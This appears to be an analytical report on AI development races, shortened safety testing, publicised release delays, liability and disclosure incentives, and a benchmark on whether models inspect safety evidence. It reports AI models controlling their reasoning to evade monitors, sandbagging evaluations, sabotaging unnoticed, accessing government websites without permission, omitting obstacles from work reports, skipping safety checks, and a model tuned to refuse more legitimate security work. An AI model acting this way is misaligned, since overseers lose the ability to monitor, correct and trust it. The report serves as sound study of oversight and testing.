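More information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous, according to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the paper's model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of precaution.

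Suppose two teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and their abilities can differ by up to twice the progress a team gives up by taking full precautions. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own ability, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. If both know both abilities, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

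The risk of disaster can be higher when teams know only their own abilities than when they know everyone's. If a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster, and ability varies by half as much as full precautions would set a team back, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own abilities, 67 per cent when they know everyone's and 50 per cent when they know no one's.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds prize-sharing to this model. In the first example, where all abilities are known, the risk falls from 42 to 30 per cent if the winner must give half its profits to good causes and the teams value money given to those causes half as much as their own profits. Partial sharing helps more here than in Tan's model because the teams can increase their precautions by small amounts, while Tan's players can only deploy or hold back.

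Besides knowing how close a rival is, a developer may learn what the rival's tests have found, which can help with its own decision. Suppose a rival reports a defect in its model, and the developer in the opening example now thinks its own model is 30 per cent likely to have one. It would no longer release the model untested, and a perfect test would be worth 7 weeks of delay instead of 5, even at a cost of 10 a week. The rival's report may also show the developer which test to run or prompt it to search its old records, as OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to do.

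A shared warning is less certain to slow a race. In Tan's model, a finding that disaster would be worse than expected changes nothing. A finding that both players' systems are only 50 per cent likely to be safe, instead of 90 per cent, reduces the advantage of leading from 80 to 40 but does not remove it. Players would stop racing only if the probability of safety fell below 10 per cent. Tan therefore expects even a limited disaster to have little effect, unless governments respond by imposing liability or making the winner share the prize.

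In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh, a finding that raises the estimated risk from 8 to 15 per cent a year would make a joint slowdown possible, and a finding that raises it to 25 per cent would rule out a lasting race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the risk. If only one firm knew, it would have a selfish reason to tell the other, because a rival that still believed the risk was 8 per cent would keep racing and risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A result that lowered the estimated risk could restart the race.

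Gan's results imply that if all three laboratories learned that the hazard at every level was twice what they had thought, they would cut capability research from 50 to less than 9 per cent of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe would then be roughly 70 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if they did not slow down. If shared findings instead made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the laboratories would speed up, and the risk would fall from 75 to 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they kept the same speed.

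The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model already know how dangerous each level of precaution is, so a new safety result would change their behaviour only if it revealed something about progress. Real safety results often reveal such information. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it warned others about a danger but also told its competitors how capable the model was. If a leader announces that it needs three months for repairs, its rivals learn that the lead has shrunk. Developers could reduce this problem by describing a failure and its remedy without disclosing the model's scores or launch date.

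### Facts that would decide between the models

How danger affects a race depends largely on what rivals do when one developer holds back. If a rival launches an equally risky model within days, the delay prevents almost nothing, as Tan assumes. If the rival also waits, or its own model is months away, a large danger is a reason to wait. To study how rivals respond, researchers could compare the launch dates companies had planned before a competitor's delay with their actual launch dates. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is a possible case, but any rivals that also slowed down might have been responding to the same evidence of danger rather than to OpenAI's decision. The comparison would need to include companies that knew about the slowdown but not the evidence.

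Experiments give a first indication of how people behave when they compete. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game by the researchers Domingos and Han in which an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1. A race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe moves raise the chance that a company loses all its winnings at the end, but the failure does not affect its rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's previous moves and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Responding to an opponent's moves could sustain mutual restraint, but the effect of being behind suggests that showing people they are behind can be dangerous. We cannot infer from either finding how a company's board would decide about a real release.

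The models also differ on whether developers should be able to see each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can only take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other as the race continues, so each can slow down knowing that it would notice if the other sped up. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but trigger a rush near the end, when a player sees that its rival is about to win. Comparing the date each company first uses a new AI model internally with the date its competitors learn of it would show whether there is enough time to respond.

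The value of being first is easier to measure. In Gan's scenario, a one-year lead over two equally matched rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 per cent. If customers return quickly when a competitor catches up, the real advantage is smaller than this, and a developer loses less by waiting for a test. Sales records from past launches could show how many customers a developer lost for each week a rival was ahead, and how many came back.

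## How long developers have tested, and which releases they held back

Competition gives developers reasons to shorten their tests, and OpenAI appears to have done so between 2023 and 2025. In the last five months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models or training and said so publicly. Most of the well-documented cases concern these two companies, and the accounts of shortened tests come largely from anonymous sources.

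### From six months to a few days

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after six months of testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May. In April 2025 testers had only days to test a new model, o3, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. The same people called the tests less thorough and short of resources, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

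EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* puts the reduction in testing time from GPT-4 to o3 at more than 95 per cent. It compares six months for GPT-4, from OpenAI's system card, with days for o3, from the Financial Times's unnamed sources, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. The six months could cover the whole period in which OpenAI studied and repaired GPT-4, while "days" describes how long individual testers had with o3. The Financial Times wrote that tests which once had weeks or months now had a few days. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, shortened this to a change from months to days. Going from three weeks to three days would still be a cut of 86 per cent.

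Testers discovered some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months. If they had had only a few days, they might not have found them before release. But the date of a discovery doesn't show how much time it required. The testers may have worked towards it for two months, or they may have first tried the right method in week eight and succeeded within hours. In the second case, they could start with that method on the next model, and a shorter window would be enough. If developers published the day on which testers made each serious finding, outsiders could estimate what testers would have missed in a shorter window.

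OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can explain part of the change, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it saves much less time in trials with human novices. The Frontier Model Forum expects a check for a single dangerous skill to take between a few days and a couple of weeks, so even one such check could have taken up all of o3's testing time.

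The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run one kind of safety test only on older, less capable models. The company had committed to testing whether someone could adapt a model for misuse, for instance to develop biological weapons. This requires outside experts and further training (fine-tuning) on specially built data sets. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but it gave no such result for any newer model. OpenAI says that it follows best practice and documents what it does, and no common standard required the fine-tuning.

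A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested snapshots of its models, called checkpoints, and then kept developing the models before release. OpenAI says these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It could support this claim by repeating a sample of the tests on each released version.

OpenAI relied on a similar argument for GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting in which the model uses extra computing power in parallel to answer a question. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests in that setting because it considered the results for the ordinary gpt-5-thinking strong proxies. The argument is more convincing here than for a checkpoint, since both settings use the same trained model. But extra computing power can help a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail, including dangerous ones.

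### What evaluators can do in the time they get

In July 2026, outside testers, again anonymous, made similar complaints to Axios about having days instead of weeks to test a model. They also objected to caps on their use of the model, which can matter more than the number of days.

To judge a testing window, a reader needs to know both its length and the number of runs the developer allowed. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 3,000 runs. Testers with two days and 5,000 runs a day have a 96 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, while testers with ten days but only 500 runs a day have an 81 per cent chance.

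A lack of money can limit testing as much as a lack of time. EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, was asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that his team would need to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the governments of Russia and North Korea bid up the price. The flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model was tested.

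Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks the short windows, capped access and expensive tests all arise because developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He is a named source with experience of the work, but he was explaining the complaints in general and gave no dates for a particular model.

GPT-6 Astra is one of the few models with a stated testing period. Apollo Research had three days to test it, although almost four weeks passed between OpenAI's first public warning about the model and its release. Fiegerman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* that OpenAI planned to use the delay partly for tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

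Different evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the broader biological tests that OpenAI ran itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and did worse on them because of it, deliberately or not. The tests may also have measured different skills. Either way, a developer that relied on only one of these evaluators could have been misled, however long the evaluator had worked.

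Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, questions whether the time before public release is the right thing to measure. He argues that a capable model with harmful aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. A developer that did this could give evaluators several months with successive snapshots of the model but only a few days with the final version. Counting only those days would greatly understate how long the developer had tested.

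### Missing, partial and revised system cards

Outsiders usually learn about a model's tests from its system card, but not every release has one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a technical safety report, according to EA Crux Project. OpenAI also published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover the Pro version. In such cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the company did not test the product, tested it without publishing the results, or considered a related model's results sufficient.

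OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of the release, 3 September 2026, and then revised it several times. According to the card's change log, OpenAI explained on 9 September which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the training. That relationship matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also added a warning, missing from the card on release day, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

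On the same date, OpenAI rewrote a section on how often Astra reasons about how its work will be graded or monitored. It removed a chart comparing models on this measure, to reduce confusion, and added examples. On 22 September, when it corrected the health scores, it also added Astra's results on updated versions of the alignment tests. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", a new kind of always-on agent powered by Astra.

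These revisions gave readers better information, and the change log shows what changed and when. But readers got some of it only after the developer had decided to release the model. Readers also can't tell much from a system card's publication date about when the developer knew its contents.

### Delays that became public

The table lists five decisions to hold back a model or its training. Only two followed a test result that the developer cited.

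| What the developer held back | Announced | Reason given | Who gave it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | July 2025 | Time for more safety tests | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | OpenAI published the weights in August 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | OpenAI and Altman | Release began on 3 September |
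| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | The model did not stay within its authorisation as well as OpenAI wanted | OpenAI | OpenAI scrapped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | 30 November 2026 | Time for safety measures to keep up | Dario Amodei | Pause in force when announced |
| First training stage of Anthropic's next model | 30 November 2026 | A higher standard of safety, no incident | Amodei | Start moved from November to January at the earliest |

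These delays became public in different ways. OpenAI had already announced when it would publish the open-weight model, so people would have noticed a delay even if the company had said nothing. OpenAI disclosed Astra's delay itself, although the model had no public launch date. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on GPT-6.1. Developers can also postpone unannounced models without telling anyone, so there have probably been more delays than the public knows about.

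The cluster of cases in late 2026 may therefore partly reflect greater openness. By September, Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, which gave companies a reason to mention models they had held back. Two years earlier, announcing the same delay might have looked like admitting commercial failure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check this only for decisions Anthropic has made public.

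### Held back after a test result

For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence came about four weeks before the release. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer" because of the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

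Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had earlier limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, another model with strong hacking abilities, so the claim fits best if it refers to slowing development rather than limiting release. The Astra results were not the only reason for the training pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August. OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its research and wanted time to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring.

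Altman had said on the first day that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available. If he meant that the company would release it whatever further tests showed, those tests could change only the date and the safeguards. OpenAI reported on 1 September that the tests had confirmed the danger, and it began the release two days later. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got access first and that other paying customers were to follow.

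Nobody can measure how long OpenAI delayed the release, because the company had not published an earlier date. The 27 days between the announcement and the release include work that OpenAI would have had to do anyway. Nobody can observe how much harm Astra would have caused if OpenAI had released it in early August with weaker safeguards, either.

On release day, OpenAI also had evidence that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

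OpenAI gave two reasons for reassurance. Astra had mostly done these things when instructed to, and it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This comparison may understate Astra's misbehaviour, because a monitor that Astra can evade may miss some of it. OpenAI extended its monitoring to outside customers and continued to investigate, but it did not postpone the release further.

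OpenAI also had the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but this time it abandoned the version. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns among the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. This account has firmer support than the reports about o3's tests because it comes from a named official. However, it contains no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or whether another company would have released it.

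OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, for a different reason. It had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. The evidence behind this pause came from what agents had already done outside the company, not from a planned test.

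OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after announcing that it was holding back GPT-6.1. It attributed that decision to faults in how well GPT-6.1 stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is similar to GPT-6.1's reporting fault. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. OpenAI was therefore willing to release a model with a known weakness in an area that had contributed to the earlier decision, though this does not prove that it lowered its standard, because GPT-6.1 may have been much worse at reporting obstacles.

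Other results led OpenAI to restrict GPT-6.2 instead of holding it back. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, V8, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that the model could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, although no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Early tests also showed that GPT-6.2 was easier to persuade to break its rules than GPT-6 Astra was.

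OpenAI made GPT-6.2 refuse more of the riskiest requests by default. It accepts that this obstructs some legitimate security research and makes the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted cyber work. Because of the test results, users lost some help with harmless tasks, but OpenAI did not postpone the launch, so looking only for postponed launches would miss this effect.

### Held back as a precaution

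OpenAI's postponement of its open-weight model is the clearest early example of a developer delaying a release to obtain evidence. In July 2025, about a week before the planned launch, Altman announced that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* notes that OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer. Altman cited no worrying result, though he may have known of one. A precautionary delay makes particular sense for an open-weight model because the developer cannot recall the weights after release.

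A month later OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines High capability in biology, but it treated gpt-5-thinking as High anyway, turned on the corresponding safeguards and released it. OpenAI could do this because it runs GPT-5 as a service and can keep adjusting the safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards or run it without them.

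Anthropic's decisions of November 2026 affected both the release of finished models and the start of a new one. Amodei announced in an essay that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He also introduced a 14-day wait before new models may be used to help improve future ones.

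Although that statement rules out an incident as the trigger, Anthropic did have evidence of problems. Earlier in the year, it had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and the delay freed more staff for that search. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called this number typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. He did not say how many of the issues were serious.

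Anthropic has described in some detail how it is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and began improving the data and tasks it uses in training. Such a delay can be worthwhile even if no test result is due, because it changes the next model's safeguards. The essay also presents the company's voluntary steps as proof that it believes in the laws it wants, so Anthropic had a political reason to publicise the delay.

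Six weeks is a substantial delay by Amodei's reckoning, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI adds that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so there was no obvious sign that investors objected to the delay, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

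Less is known about the pause on general release than about the pretraining delay. A CNN report carried by Scripps News says that Anthropic wants its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, and that Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches costly. His denial that an incident was responsible referred to the pretraining delay and may not apply to the release pause. Anthropic had continued to release models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Amodei set a date in January for the company to decide whether to extend the pretraining delay. The reports of his essay give no such date for the release pause and name no test that a model would have to pass to end it.

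## Why a developer might postpone or avoid a test

After testing GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, OpenAI slowed its training, tightened security and delayed the release. Without the tests, it would have avoided the delays and extra security work, at least for a while. After a bad result, a developer may also have to inform a government or, if harm follows, explain in court why it went ahead.

### When a result costs more than it saves

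In the example used so far, a release brings in 100 and there is a 10 per cent chance of a defect that causes a loss of 600. A developer that bears a quarter of the loss gets 85 on average if it releases the model untested and 90 if it first runs a perfect test, so the test is worth 5. Suppose now that a bad result brings duties that cost 60, such as stricter security and an outside investigation, even if the developer withholds the model. These duties have an expected cost of 6, which lowers the average return from testing first to 84, one less than from releasing untested. The developer will then skip the test even if it is free and instant.

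The duties have this effect because they cost the developer more than it saves by learning about a defect in time. It avoids its 150 share of the loss but gives up 100 in income, so it saves only 50. A developer that bore the whole loss would save 500 and would run the test despite the duties. Duties that follow a bad result therefore discourage testing most when the developer bears little of the harm and so already has little reason to test.

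A penalty for harm from untested models can restore the incentive to test. With a penalty of 30, releasing untested is worth 82 and testing first is worth 84. The developer would wait only half a week for that gain of 2. The penalty would have to be 510 to make it wait up to 12.5 weeks, the limit that is best for society. Adding the developer's own share of 150 gives 660, which equals the whole loss plus the cost of the duties it escaped by not testing.

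The penalty also depends on what counts as a test. The table shows how much the developer gains by testing instead of releasing untested.

| Test | No penalty | Penalty of 30 if the model was untested | Penalty of 30 for any harm a perfect test would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every defect | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Finds 60% of defects | −0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Finds nothing | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If any test is enough to avoid the penalty for not testing, the developer does best with a test that finds nothing, because the developer then also avoids the duties that a finding would trigger. Courts or regulators can remove this advantage by asking what a good test would have found.

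Sometimes the developer would rather postpone the test than skip it or run it before release. Suppose that customers use the model for 20 weeks, harm builds up evenly, and the developer loses only 20 from a bad result if the model is already in use. Testing in week ten is then worth 85.5 to the developer, against 85 for never testing and 84 for testing before release. By then, however, a defective model has done 300 of harm, of which the developer bears only 75.

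Real rules can also give developers a reason to postpone a test. Under a framework like OpenAI's, a developer that tested for Critical abilities only at the end of training would not have to pay for Critical-level safeguards during training.

### Liability and the incentive to learn

The main legal analysis of this problem, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), considers someone who doesn't know whether an activity is dangerous but can find out at a fixed cost, for instance through extra laboratory tests. As summarised in *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), it concludes that strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm it causes however careful it was, gives the right incentive both to learn and to take care. In the example, a developer that must pay the full 600 values the perfect test at 50, which is also what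 the test is worth to society.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it fell short of a required standard of care, so its incentive to test depends on that standard. Suppose a court judges the developer by what it actually knew. Releasing an untested model with a 10 per cent chance of a defect looks reasonable, since society gains 40 on average, so the developer pays nothing for any harm and keeps the 100. If it runs the test, it has to withhold the model one time in ten and gets 90 on average. The developer therefore expects to earn 10 more by not testing.

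Shavell found two negligence rules that avoid this. One requires the care the company would have taken if it had done all the research worth doing. The other makes the company liable if either its research or its care was inadequate. Under both, a developer that skips a worthwhile test can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

A standard that courts set with hindsight, according to how dangerous the activity really was, also gives the wrong incentive. Negligence rules can even lead to too much research, because a company that meets the standard doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs, so finding out what the standard requires can be worth more to the company than to society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, attribute this argument to Kaplow and Shavell (1992).

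Strict liability gives a company too little reason to test if it could not pay for the whole loss. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) studies firms in this position that also know more about their products than the regulator does. It shows that the regulator can replace any workable scheme with a scale of payments that depends only on what evidence the firm had gathered when the damage occurred, without asking what the firm believed before testing. The penalty of 30 for untested models is a simple scale of this kind.

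Goeschl and Pfrommer point out another limit, which matters for harms that appear only in use. In their model, everyone learns whether a new technology is dangerous if enough people use it in the first period. Under strict liability, early users pay for all the harm they do but get no reward for what others learn from their experience. If the technology doesn't look worth using on the existing evidence, nobody uses it, so nobody finds out whether it is dangerous. When the possible gains and losses are large, a negligence rule can do better. Users who take the required care don't pay for the remaining harm, and the regulator can set the requirement so that only those with the most to gain take part. A developer whose model has faults that appear only in use is in a similar position, since its competitors also learn from its failures.

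### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A developer can also lose customers over a bad test result if it has to publish it. In 1985 the economists Matthews and Postlewaite examined testing and disclosure when tests are free. If buyers know that a test is free, they have good reason to suspect that a silent seller is hiding something, but if tests are expensive, the seller may simply not have run one.

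In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model a market in which each firm sells a different product and can run an expensive test to learn how much harm it does. Buyers bear the harm, and they can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested its product.

For example, suppose that a product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to do harm of 0 or 8 to each buyer. Buyers' valuations of the product are spread evenly up to 10. The most a seller can earn is (10 − h)²/4, where h is the harm that buyers expect. A test costs 5 for 40 per cent of sellers and 20 for the rest.

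| Seller's profit before the cost of the test | Must disclose results | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and finds no harm | 25 | 25 |
| Tests and finds harm of 8 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Does not test | 9 | 6.25 |
| Average gain from testing | 4 | 9.4 |

If sellers must disclose their results, they gain only 4 by testing, which is less than the cheapest test costs, so nobody tests. If they may stay silent, testing gains them more, and the 40 per cent with cheap tests run them. The gain is larger partly because a seller with a bad result can hide among those that never tested. Sellers that don't test also earn less, because buyers suspect that some silent sellers are hiding bad results and so expect harm of 5 from them instead of 4.

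More testing can leave society worse off. In this example, buyers and sellers together gain 13.5 per product when disclosure is compulsory and nobody tests, but 13 when sellers may stay silent. In the second case, some buyers unknowingly buy the harmful product, and the tests cost money. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, but they found no simple condition that determines which. Shavell had earlier favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), because the freedom to stay silent can lead them to invest too much in information. The example shows this too, since a seller gains 9.4 from a test worth at most 8 to society.

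If liability law makes firms compensate buyers for all harm, buyers no longer care how dangerous a product is, so the disclosure rule does not affect sales. The conflict between disclosure and testing would also disappear if a government could decide exactly which tests each firm must run, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

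The model fits harms to users better than harms to other people. People who might get a wrong medicine dose from a chatbot have a reason to avoid a developer that publishes no test results. Companies that want help with programming have much less reason to avoid an AI system that could help criminals attack somebody else. When the harm falls on other people, a duty to disclose test results affects developers mainly through governments and public opinion. The model also assumes that the state can find out whether a developer has tested. Otherwise, a developer could run the test in secret and publish only good results.

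### Experiments on avoiding information

People sometimes avoid information even when nobody would punish them for having it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied this using versions of the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to divide money with another who has no say. According to the summary in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), participants used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices while still appearing fair. Dana, Weber and Kuang called this "moral wiggle room". Later work found that deliberate ignorance can also protect people's self-image, and that people put off learning things that would oblige them to act.

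A manager who suspects that a test would stop a launch may have similar motives. But a participant in a laboratory game decides privately about a small sum, while a company's decision about a test usually involves several people, some of whom may want to know the result.

Tafveez tested whether AI models avoid information in this way. His benchmark, SAFE, gives a model a professional role and a system to deploy in healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. The model must either inspect the safety evidence or deploy immediately. If it inspects the evidence, it sees a finding and chooses whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing.

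The benchmark's 900 scenarios vary in the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspecting, and how the prompt presents the evidence. Tafveez ran each scenario five times on four models. The first three columns of results come from scenarios that offered a named report directly. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 50 scenarios, many chosen because models had often skipped the inspection or had been sensitive to how the evidence was presented.

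| Model | Inspected overall | From negligible to high severity | From 10% to 70% probability | From free to a cost of 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly all | Nearly all throughout | 100% to 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% | 100% to 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly all | 60% to 74% | 100% to 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% | 100% to 18% |

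The severity of the problem and the number of points required for the evidence strongly affected the models' choices, while the probability of a problem had only a weak effect. This is surprising because the models mostly justified their choices by comparing expected gains and losses. If every problem led to a failure, a model maximising its points would give up at most 15 points for the evidence at a probability of 10 per cent, and at most 105 at 70 per cent. It would therefore decline the evidence at 30 or 60 points in the first case and always take it in the second. The effect of severity is harder to interpret because the most severe problem was also of a different kind, involving bias against a protected group and legal risks for the company.

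The experiment with 50 scenarios also tested whether models avoid evidence because it would oblige them to act. When inspection was free but would create a duty to fix any problem, o3 inspected 86 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 inspected 96 per cent. When the prompt added that the project might be delayed or cancelled, o3's rate fell to 40 per cent and Sonnet 4.6's to 90 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always inspected in both cases. The duty alone therefore discouraged inspection only slightly, and the risk of delay or cancellation discouraged it more.

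When inspecting meant losing 60 points, mentioning a duty made two of the models more likely to inspect. GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33 per cent to about half, and Opus 4.8's from 72 to over 90 per cent. Tafveez suggests the wording may have made inspection look like a normal part of the procedure.

o3 was the exception. When Tafveez removed the duty from cases in which o3 had skipped the evidence, o3 reversed its decision in 64 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and none of the 23 cases for GPT-5.5. None of the models' explanations for skipping the evidence were classified as deliberate ignorance, but this is weak evidence about their motives, because the classification gave priority to any comparison of gains and losses, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare.

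SAFE tests AI models rather than companies, using invented scenarios. The prompts also told the models that evidence was available and what it would take to get it, while a developer has to think of the test first. At most, the results suggest how an AI agent might behave if a company let it decide whether to run a safety check.

### What the developers' own record can show

It is easiest to suspect a developer of avoiding bad results when it skips a demanding test. OpenAI reportedly ran its fine-tuning test for misuse only on older models. A bad result on a newer model might have required more safeguards or a later launch, but the cost of the test could also explain the decision. People who complained about OpenAI's shorter tests blamed its wish to release models faster, which is a different motive from fear of the results.

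Neglect would explain Anthropic's delay in finding its models' break-ins at least as well as a wish not to know, because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found soon after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI also kept testing Astra after the first worrying result.

These examples don't show how often developers avoid tests, because a developer that avoids a test, unlike one that reports bad news, has no result to disclose. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially plans for tests that staff proposed and managers cancelled. Researchers could also compare tests of similar cost and length. If developers more often dropped tests whose results would trigger safeguards, cost and haste would be less convincing explanations.

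### What pushes developers to test

Lawsuits can encourage testing if courts ask what a developer should have known. A developer that skipped a common test would then have trouble defending itself, especially if its rivals had run the test on similar models. The same reasoning can lead developers to choose a well-known but weak test over a better one that nobody else uses.

Business customers can demand test results before signing a contract. They are most likely to ask about failures that would hurt them, such as an agent deleting their files, so their demands do less to encourage tests for harm to other people.

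Employees often know which tests a company has skipped, and their concerns can change its decisions, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the risk of a leak can also discourage testing. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds that a seller under strict liability may test too little because a whistle-blower could reveal a bad result. The seller also has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product before the public notices. Protecting staff who report skipped tests would reduce the advantage of skipping them.

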